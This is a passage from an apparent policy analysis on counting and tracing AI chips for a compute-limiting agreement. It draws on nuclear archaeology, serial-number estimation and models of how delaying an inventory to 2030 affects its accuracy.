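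An archive poses a more serious risk to trade secrets. Nvidia's list would show how many chips each customer bought, and TSMC's die numbers could reveal where dies fail on a wafer, which would be useful to competitors. Firms could leave prices out of their deposits, since an inventory doesn't need them. Personal privacy is a smaller problem because most of the data concerns companies, but invoices name employees and occasionally private buyers. Firms could remove those names too.

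Theft like that alleged at TSMC is a greater risk for an archive than for a commitment. The published code is useless to a thief, but someone who stole an archive's files and three parts of the key would have a whole company's shipment list. However, a commitment can't restore a lost record. If TSMC deleted its list, the code would still prove that a list had existed, but inspectors would have nothing to compare it with. Firms should therefore commit to their records first, then keep at least two encrypted copies in different countries.

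## Reconstructing stocks years later: what nuclear archaeology shows

If firms have destroyed their records, or a rival doesn't trust those that survive, inspectors need other evidence of past production. Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two materials that make nuclear weapons possible. With their methods, called nuclear archaeology, inspectors can estimate, to within a few per cent, how much plutonium some reactors made, even decades later. Estimates of past uranium enrichment depend much more on old records, and estimates of AI chip production probably do too.

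### Why records weren't enough

A state that gives up nuclear weapons has to declare its bomb material, and it might hold back enough for a dozen bombs just in case. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, explains that inspectors would normally check the declaration by asking for the full production history and comparing it with operating logs, fuel purchases and electricity use. But people who knew a plant well could invent a false history in which all these figures agreed. Analysts can test whether old paper and ink are genuine, but someone could alter computer files without leaving a trace, and even genuine records can be wrong.

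The same equipment could have made a lot of material or very little, so a plant's design can't show how much it made. Fetter therefore looked for physical evidence of how the plant had run.

### Measuring a reactor's past output from its graphite

Many plutonium-producing reactors, including all those that made Russia's weapons plutonium, have cores of graphite blocks with channels for uranium fuel. Operators replace the fuel often, but most of the graphite stays for the reactor's whole life. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*, describes how researchers use it:

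1. Atoms splitting in the fuel release neutrons. Some neutrons turn uranium into plutonium and others enter the graphite, so plutonium production and the graphite's exposure rise together.
2. Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Neutrons change some isotopes of these elements (atoms of the same element with different masses) faster than others.
3. Researchers cut samples about 1 centimetre wide and 2 centimetres long from known positions in the core, then measure the ratio of two isotopes of the same element.
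4. A computer model of the reactor converts each ratio into the plutonium made in the nearby fuel.
5. A statistical fit estimates production between the sampled positions, and the researchers add up the whole core.

Using a ratio means that nobody has to know how much boron the graphite contained at the start. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Neutrons destroy boron-10 and leave boron-11 almost unchanged, so:

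ratio now ≈ 0.25 × e^(−*σΦ*)

Here *Φ* is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and *σ* measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. A ratio of 0.125 means that half the boron-10 is gone, and *Φ* can be calculated from that. At one point in BEPO, an early British reactor, the ratios implied 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel. A hypothetical reactor with 1,000 channels, each holding 600 centimetres of fuel, would have made 96 kilograms of plutonium if it averaged the same amount per centimetre.

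Fetter expected physical evidence of this kind to be accurate to about 10 per cent. The main test took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a commercial reactor in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that researchers took 90 samples and estimated lifetime production at 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. They didn't see the operator's production figure until afterwards, and it differed from theirs by 0.3 per cent. That was partly luck, since an estimate with a standard error of 5.2 per cent would come that close only about one time in 20.

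Information about how the reactor ran makes the method more accurate. Wood and colleagues give an error of about 7 per cent for 30 samples with very little operating information, and about 2.6 per cent with realistic knowledge of temperatures and fuel. Researchers also need to know where in the core each sample came from, so dismantling the core would make the estimate much harder.

A small percentage can still be a lot of plutonium. At Trawsfynydd, 5.2 per cent was about 190 kilograms, nearly 24 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The graphite also shows only how much plutonium was produced, so finding out where it went takes other evidence.

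### Why enrichment is harder to reconstruct

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium and can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Fetter proposed testing the leftover uranium, known as tails, to find out which it had made. A tonne of tails could come from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Another isotope, uranium-234, should distinguish the two, because the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 per cent higher after weapons-grade production. But the amount of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors also need to know which ore the plant used.

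They also need all the tails. Fetter thought these would be hard to hide, since concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tons. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, call hiding them trivially easy. The disagreement is mostly about scale. Producing one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium, about 24 kilograms, leaves roughly 4.4 tonnes of tails, and a standard American storage tank holds about 14 tonnes. A state could therefore easily hide the tails from a few weapons, but not from thousands.

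Connick and colleagues cite an uncertainty of ±120 tonnes in the world's past production of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 5,000 weapons. They suggest testing the plastic gaskets that seal a plant's pipes, because radiation from the uranium permanently changes the plastic. In laboratory tests, they could distinguish doses typical of reactor fuel from doses typical of weapons-grade uranium by measuring the heat the plastic gave off as it recrystallised. They used a particle accelerator to irradiate the samples, so the method still needs a test on gaskets from a real plant.

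### The American plutonium account

The United States had about the best conditions for an accurate account of its plutonium, because the government owned the material, controlled the sites and wanted an accurate count, but its books still didn't match its stock. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) reports that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium by 1994. The books showed 2.8 tonnes more than officials could find, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

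The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* attributes such gaps to poor measurements, material stuck in equipment, spills and clerical errors. About 68 per cent of the gap dates from before the late 1960s, when measurement was less accurate. Staff recorded hundreds of thousands of plutonium transactions a year, but many records from before 1969 survive only as summaries, according to the department.

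Workers cleaning up old sites later found 0.3 tonnes of the missing plutonium at the Rocky Flats weapons plant and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, where reactors had made plutonium. This reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes by 2009. Better surveys also raised estimates of the plutonium in old waste by more than a tonne. The U.S. Department of Energy thinks much of the remaining gap exists because records understated how much plutonium went into waste. An honest owner with full access had therefore tracked its production fairly well but its waste poorly.

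### South Africa's surviving logbooks

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then secretly dismantled them before it accepted IAEA inspections in September 1991. It declared its nuclear material the next month, but didn't admit to the weapons until March 1993.

The rules required plants to keep records for only five years, but the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that many records going back to the mid-1970s still existed. Inspectors calculated how much uranium-235 had entered and left the main enrichment plant, and the figures didn't match. Managers had probably measured the depleted uranium, or tails, carelessly because it was worth so little. Electricity data from 1980 onward agreed with the declared production.

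Inspectors needed four more visits and many thousands of records to resolve most of the mismatch. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports 22 inspection missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites in less than two years. It concludes that the declared highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled the weapons.

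Two details are particularly relevant to chips. Officials had destroyed most of the weapons documents, but inspectors compared the identification numbers on surviving components with the logbooks for each weapon and found that they matched. In 1992, South Africa also withheld shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers, as a buyer of smuggled chips might.

The 1992 inspectors found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, although they hadn't yet been officially told that there had been any weapons. They hadn't necessarily failed, since the uranium from the weapons was already back in the declared stock. Inspectors can count what a state has now correctly and still learn very little about what it did before.

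### North Korea's 90 grams

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. But the IAEA's samples from the site indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991 (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, 2013).

The samples didn't show how much plutonium North Korea had. The reactor had shut down for 70 days in 1989, long enough for operators to replace all its fuel. A full load would have contained 8.8 kilograms of plutonium, almost 100 times the declared amount, and another estimate was as high as 14 kilograms.

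Inspectors could still have settled the question by measuring fuel rods from known positions in the reactor. But in 1994 North Korea unloaded the rods very quickly, apparently mixing them up on purpose. The rods still existed, but inspectors could no longer tell where in the reactor each one had been.

| | United States | South Africa | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Ledgers from the 1940s, electronic data from the late 1960s | Operating logs from the mid-1970s, electricity data from 1980 | A declaration that samples contradicted |
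| Access | Complete, to its own sites | Every site that inspectors asked to see | Limited; North Korea resisted special inspections |
| Time | Under two years for the first public account, then 15 more years of corrections | Almost three years | Unresolved after two years |
| Result | 2.5 per cent of plutonium missing, later slightly less | Declaration consistent with past production | Anything from 90 grams to several kilograms |

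Cooperation mattered more than laboratory methods in all three cases. South Africa's declaration held up because its government opened the plants and the logs still existed.

### What carries over to chips

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium. They don't collect in pipes or dissolve into waste tanks, and most have serial numbers. If an owner cooperates, inspectors can count the surviving chips almost exactly, so the measurement errors behind much of the American plutonium gap shouldn't recur. Disposal errors still could easily, because worn-out chips are worth little and firms may record them as poorly as the South African managers recorded depleted uranium, which was also worth little to them.

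The graphite method has no equivalent for chips. Making plutonium permanently changes the reactor, but there is no known way to examine a foundry's machines and work out how many AI chips they have made. An empty data centre reveals little about the chips it once held.

Evidence of where chips used to be is also easy to lose. North Korea had to mix up the fuel rods from a whole reactor core to destroy the evidence of where each had been, but moving a server destroys the same kind of evidence even if no one means to.

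Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while owners may scrap a chip after several years. An old chip stock therefore matters less than an old plutonium stock. It is also harder to reconstruct, because owners may have shredded the missing chips, whereas missing plutonium must still exist unless someone has used it.

### What could stand in for the graphite

Foundry and packaging records are the best substitute. They share the weakness that worried Fetter, since they are still only records. But several companies in different countries hold matching records, while one government usually holds all of a weapons programme's files.

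Power bills can test a declaration, as they did in South Africa. Suppose an old bill shows that a site's computing equipment used 88 million kilowatt-hours in a year, an average of about 10 megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,472 watts per H100, that could mean 6,800 H100s running at full power or 13,600 at half power. An owner who declared 1,000 would have to explain the difference, but the bill alone can't establish the true number. Monthly bills would be more useful because they could show roughly when chips arrived and left.

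Building permits and archived satellite images would be most useful for large sites that have since closed.

Scrapped chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear waste. Researchers are already trying to work out a reactor's history from its waste, and Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, identified the type of reactor correctly in almost all of 600 simulated cases. The test was fairly easy, because it used the same computer models to produce the data and to interpret it. A recycler could simply read the number on each chip, but this would have to start before the chips were shredded, because very little can be learned from them afterwards.

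### Estimating production from serial numbers

Surviving chips can also be used to estimate how many a factory made. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and the same calculation works for any product numbered consecutively.

Suppose a factory numbers a production run from 1 upwards, and inspectors find five chips at random, with the numbers 14,200, 31,700, 48,900, 66,300 and 82,000. The run must include at least 82,000 chips. The numbers are about 16,400 apart on average, so there is probably a gap of about that size above the highest one too. With *m* as the highest number and *k* as the number of chips found, the standard estimate is:

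total ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

This gives 82,000 + 16,400 − 1 = 98,399. For an upper limit, inspectors can calculate the run size above which a highest number of 82,000 or less would be unlikely. In a run of *N* chips, the chance that all *k* chips have numbers no higher than *m* is about (*m*/*N*)^*k*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *N* = *m* ÷ 0.05^(1/*k*), or about 149,000.

More chips narrow the range quickly. Here are typical results for a run of 100,000:

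| Chips found | Highest number | Estimated total | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82,000 | 98,399 | 149,000 |
| 50 | 98,000 | 99,959 | 104,000 |
| 500 | 99,800 | 99,999 | 100,400 |

Inspectors could estimate the size of a production run to within a few per cent from the serial numbers of fifty chips, which is about as accurate as the graphite method. They wouldn't need any of the manufacturer's files, but they would need to know how it assigns serial numbers, and the chips would have to be a fair sample of the run.

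### When serial numbers mislead

Random numbering defeats the method. If a manufacturer gives 100,000 chips random numbers between 1 and 1 billion, the formula will produce an answer near 1 billion, which is the size of the range and is unrelated to how many chips exist.

Inspectors could then use repeat sightings instead. If they record 1,000 chips at random, later record another 1,000 at random and find 10 chips on both lists, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000. This works with any numbering system but is much less precise. The overlap could easily have been 6 or 14 by chance, which would give estimates of about 167,000 or 71,000.

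Gaps in the numbering cause smaller errors. A manufacturer might start a new block of numbers each month or for each factory, in which case inspectors should estimate each block separately. If the numbers identify dies, inspectors also have to allow for failed dies and for chips that contain two dies.

A biased sample is more dangerous because the result can look precise. Suppose an owner hides the last 40,000 chips of a run of 100,000, and inspectors see 50 of the others. The highest serial number they see might be 58,800, which gives an estimate of about 60,000 and an upper limit of about 62,000. The true total is far above that limit, and seeing more of the same 60,000 chips would make the inspectors more confident in the wrong estimate.

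However, a single chip from the hidden group could expose the error. If a chip numbered 95,000 turned up at a reseller, inspectors would know that the manufacturer had used numbers at least that high. Like the North Korean samples, it would contradict the declaration without giving the true total.

Serial numbers would be most useful for chips made in China, since outsiders can't see SMIC's or Huawei's production logs. Investigators who take Huawei chips apart to find out who made them could also record the serial numbers. They would have to learn Huawei's numbering system and obtain chips made on many dates and sold to many buyers.

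## Estimating what delay costs in accuracy

Waiting until 2030 would make an inventory less accurate, mostly because of chips that nobody has made yet. A rough model of this effect starts at the end of 2025, the latest date with public estimates of both the world's stock (about 20 million H100e) and the chips smuggled into China (about 660,000). The smuggled chips stand in for all untraced chips, although the real number could be higher. The early inventory describes holdings at the end of 2025, and the late one, which officials first attempt in January 2030, describes holdings at the end of 2029.

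### What gets harder and what gets easier

By January 2030, American exporters could have destroyed their records of most shipments made before 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so those older chips, 6.7 million H100e, make up about a third of the end-2025 total. Exporters could start destroying records of the other two thirds that month.

Gaps in the records from resales also accumulate. If a tenth of all chips change hands each year and a fifth of those sales leave no usable record, 2 per cent of the chips will have a break in their ownership history after one year, and almost 8 per cent after four.

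A late inventory would also need records from more companies, since Google now has a second design partner and outside buyers for its TPUs. TPU shipments through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Undetected smuggling would continue in the meantime.

But some evidence improves with time. Amazon's disclosure corrected the Trainium2 estimate about a month after Epoch AI published it, and catching a smuggler in 2028 could reveal shipments from 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure refers to the power drawn by computing equipment, the chips would amount to about 1 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all B200s. Both are well above Epoch AI's central estimate, though the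 gigawatt figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Methods are also improving. In October 2026 Epoch AI began using customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. This works as long as nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Built-in location checks may be common by 2030, but they will do little to help locate older chips that lack them.

### How quickly the old chips stop mattering

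If the world's stock doubles every year, it will reach 320 million H100e by the end of 2029. The 660,000 untraced chips would then fall from 3.3 per cent of the total to 0.2 per cent, even if every one of them still worked. Other growth rates give these results:

| Yearly growth | Stock at end of 2029 (H100e) | Share of the old untraced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 131 million | 0.5% |
| 2× | 320 million | 0.2% |
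| 2.25× | 513 million | 0.13% |
| 2.5× | 781 million | 0.08% |
| 3.3× | 2.4 billion | 0.03% |

The 3.3-fold rate is Emberson's older estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the 2.5-fold rate is the slower growth in sales since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very fast AI progress, used a 2.25-fold rate.

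Limits on electricity supply make the highest rates unlikely. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an International Energy Agency study that counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. At the B200's power use, that could run about 60 million H100e, or 180 million if chips become three times as efficient. Smaller sites would add to this, but 2.4 billion H100e still looks infeasible.

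The slowest rate roughly corresponds to power demand doubling and efficiency tripling, which would multiply the stock by six. But sales in 2026 have probably already brought the total to about 45 million, so growth would have to drop to about 1.4-fold a year from 2027 to match the slow case.

Retirement could remove the old chips altogether. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. If chips last three or four years, every chip sold by the end of 2025 would be gone by the end of 2029. If they last five years, only the chips smuggled in 2025, about 480,000 H100e, would be left. If they last six, nearly all would be left.

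These are lifetimes for ordinary commercial use. Hidden chips may not retire on the same schedule as Microsoft's, because an owner who can't legally buy replacements has a good reason to keep old chips running, and one who holds them as a secret reserve may barely use them.

H100e shares may even overstate how much old chips matter for running finished models. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

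### The chips that go untraced next

The calculation so far assumes, without evidence, that officials can trace every chip sold after 2025. If sales followed the growth in installed chips that Epoch AI reports, buyers acquired about 4.9 million H100e in 2024 and 13.3 million in 2025. Smugglers took an estimated 159,000 of these (3.2 per cent) in 2024 and 480,000 (3.6 per cent) in 2025.

If the stock doubles each year and 3.3 per cent of new chips go untraced, smugglers and careless record-keepers will add 9.9 million untraced H100e by the end of 2029, fifteen times the old stock. The total would be about 10.6 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

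| Assumption | Range tried | Untraced at end of 2029 (H100e) | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 1.6× to 2.5× | 4.3 to 25.8 million | 3.3% throughout |
| Chip lifetime | 3 to 6 years | 9.2 to 10.6 million | 3.3% throughout |
| Untraced share of new chips | 0.1% to 5% | 1.0 to 15.7 million | 0.3% to 4.9% |

The untraced share of new chips matters most. Growth greatly changes the number of missing chips but not their share of the total, and chip lifetime hardly affects either. If just 0.22 per cent of sales went untraced, new untraced chips would outnumber the old ones.

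Nobody knows what the share will be. Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may reduce diversion, and the November 2026 export rule should leave more records. But if SMIC's records stay closed, outsiders will be unable to trace most Chinese-designed chips either. These chips provide another 4 or 5 per cent of the world's computing power, so the true share could be well above the range in the table.

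The objection that an early baseline would soon cover only a small part of the stock is therefore correct for a baseline of chips from 2025, but it gives no reason to expect an inventory in 2030 to be accurate. An early count would help much more if it led to tracking of new chips than if it only found old ones.

### Why a late subtraction could miss them

Dilution also makes the old chips harder to detect. With good company records, inspectors might know the unaccounted-for stock to within 0.75 per cent of the total. If the total is 20 million H100e, the error is 150,000, so a gap of 660,000 would be detectable. Once the total reaches 320 million, the error is 2.4 million, and the same gap would fall within it.

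Inspectors could get around this by doing the subtraction separately for each model. Nvidia will have stopped making H100s long before 2030, so the production total for that model won't grow. Most of the error would then come from retirements. If owners had scrapped 10 million H100e of the older models and their disposal records were off by 5 per cent, the error would be 500,000 H100e, nearly as large as the gap. An early count avoids most of this error because few owners have scrapped their chips yet. This is the best reason to think that delay would make estimates of today's stock less accurate.

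### A small share can still be a lot of computing power

A stock of 660,000 H100e is large in absolute terms. It is about what xAI had at the end of 2025, and more than twice the 300,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the largest single data centre in June of that year. According to Epoch AI, a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

Better algorithms make the same chips more useful each year. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues estimate is a rough figure, so it is worth trying others. Take a training job that needs 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025:

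| Yearly gain from algorithms | H100e needed at end of 2029 | Such jobs that 660,000 H100e could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 6 |
| 2× | 6,250 | about 105 |
| 3× | 1,235 | about 530 |
| 5× | 160 | about 4,100 |

Even a twofold gain would bring the job below 10,000 H100e, where satellites start to miss sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hardware progress and training methods that need less communication between sites also make sites harder to detect, because the computing fits into smaller buildings or spreads across several.

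Whether this answers the dilution argument depends on what an agreement is for. If it is meant to keep a balance between two rivals, a hidden 0.2 per cent hardly matters, since everyone's algorithms improve together. But if it is meant to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous system, the number of hidden chips matters rather than their share of the total. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict training limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100e, running at half its rated speed, would pass the lowest limit in a little over a day and the highest in about three years.

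The reply has two weaknesses. First, a threefold gain on ordinary training tasks may not carry over to whatever capability an agreement is meant to prevent. Second, worn-out chips pose no danger however much algorithms improve, so the argument is strongest for an agreement in the next few years. It is also stronger for the 10 million chips that might go untraced between now and 2030 than for the 660,000 that already have.

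### If supply stays concentrated

Delay would reduce accuracy less if a few companies still made and owned most chips in 2030, because a late inventory could then still get most of its total from those companies. Such concentration is quite possible. The share owned by the five largest American hyperscalers rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the supply chain to disperse soon.

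Concentration does much more to keep the production total accurate than to keep ownership records accurate, because chips owned outside the hyperscalers are harder to trace. Even if the hyperscalers kept the same share while the stock doubled each year, the amount owned by everyone else would grow from 5.8 million H100e to 93 million in four years. Investigators would then have sixteen times as much computing power to trace through small cloud companies, resellers and national projects.

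### If an early count makes holders hide chips

Chip holders who learn that a count is coming might expect a limit to follow and start hiding chips. There seems to be no direct evidence on how AI companies or governments would react, but the Soviet transfers east of the Urals are a reason for concern.

In the model, a small increase in concealment would cancel the benefit of an early count. Suppose the count traces half of the untraced chips, or 330,000 H100e. If it also raised the untraced share of new chips from 3.3 to 3.41 per cent, holders would hide another 330,000 H100e by the end of 2029, cancelling the gain. If it lowered the share by the same amount, the gain would double.

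This is a serious objection to a count that governments announce long in advance and don't follow up. It is weaker against a count that uses a past cut-off date and starts from vendors' files, because holders can't change what Nvidia has already recorded. Preserving records should provoke even less hiding, because nobody has to declare anything.

### One count, yearly counts or preserved records

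A one-off count goes out of date quickly. If the stock doubles each year, the count covers half of the world's computing power after one year and about 6 per cent after four. If the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, the count covers 40 per cent after one year and less than 3 per cent after four.

To compare the options, suppose that 3.3 per cent of new chips still go untraced and that every option ends with a full inventory in January 2030. Investigators get one attempt at each untraced chip. They find its owner half the time if the sale was less than a year ago, but only a fifth of the time if it was earlier. If firms have preserved their records, the success rate for earlier sales is two fifths. These rates are guesses, but they make the trade-offs visible:

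| Preparation before 2030 | Still untraced (H100e) | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 million | 2.1% |
| One count, for the end of 2025 | 6.7 million | 2.1% |
| Preserved records only | 5.8 million | 1.8% |
| A count every year | 5.3 million | 1.7% |

The single count helps very little here because half the chips in the 2030 inventory would be less than a year old. It would mainly be useful as a baseline to compare with later declarations, and as practice for officials who have never counted chips.

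Preserving records gives about two thirds of the benefit of counting every year, for far less work. That result depends heavily on the guess of two fifths. Smugglers' resales often leave no honest record to preserve. If preserved files raised the success rate for earlier sales only from 20 to 25 per cent, the benefit would shrink to about 260,000 H100e.

Yearly counts may also deter diversion, an effect the table leaves out. A reseller who expects to be asked about the same serial numbers every December takes a bigger risk by diverting the chips. If yearly counts cut the untraced share of new chips from 3.3 to 1 per cent, only 1.9 million H100e would remain untraced in 2030, or 0.6 per cent of the stock. This would reduce the untraced stock more than any amount of work on chips sold before 2026 could.
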